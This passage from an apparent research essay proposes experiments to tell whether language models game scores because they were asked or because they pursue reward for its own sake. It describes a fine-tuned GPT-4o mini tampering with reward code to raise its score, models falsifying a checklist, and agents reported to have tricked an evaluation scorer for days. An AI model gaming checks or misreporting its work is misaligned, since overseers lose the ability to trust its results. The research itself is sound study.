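A useful control would keep the tasks and scores the same and change only the words around them. If the researchers showed the score without asking for improvement, a model that had gamed the task only to comply with that request should stop. A model that aims for high reward should continue, and so might one that reads the score as a hint. If the researchers then told the model plainly that the scorer is broken and that the user wants an accurate report, only a model that pursues the score for its own sake would have a reason to falsify the checklist.

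The simpler test of asking for the lowest possible score wouldn't work here, because the honest report is the one that scores −1, so an honest model and an obedient one would both give it. That test needs a task in which neither answer involves a lie, such as a choice between two writing styles. Song and colleagues' experiments would suit it well. Researchers could ask for lower rewards instead of higher ones and check whether the responses get worse as readily as they got better.

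The further training of GPT-4o mini is a stronger reason to suspect a learned goal, because the outer loop did select for gaming in that case, and the model then tampered in a way it had not practiced. In one transcript, the model wrote in its reasoning that the purpose of the change was a higher score. But the prompt still described the training process and the scores, so the model may have learned to act this way only when the prompt mentions them. Researchers could test this by removing all mention of training and scores from the prompt, leaving the model able to edit the reward code, and checking whether it still does.

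There is less evidence to answer the same question about recent systems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI's agents worked for days in July 2026 to trick the scorer of a hacking evaluation. Their training is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether an outer objective had favored such behavior.
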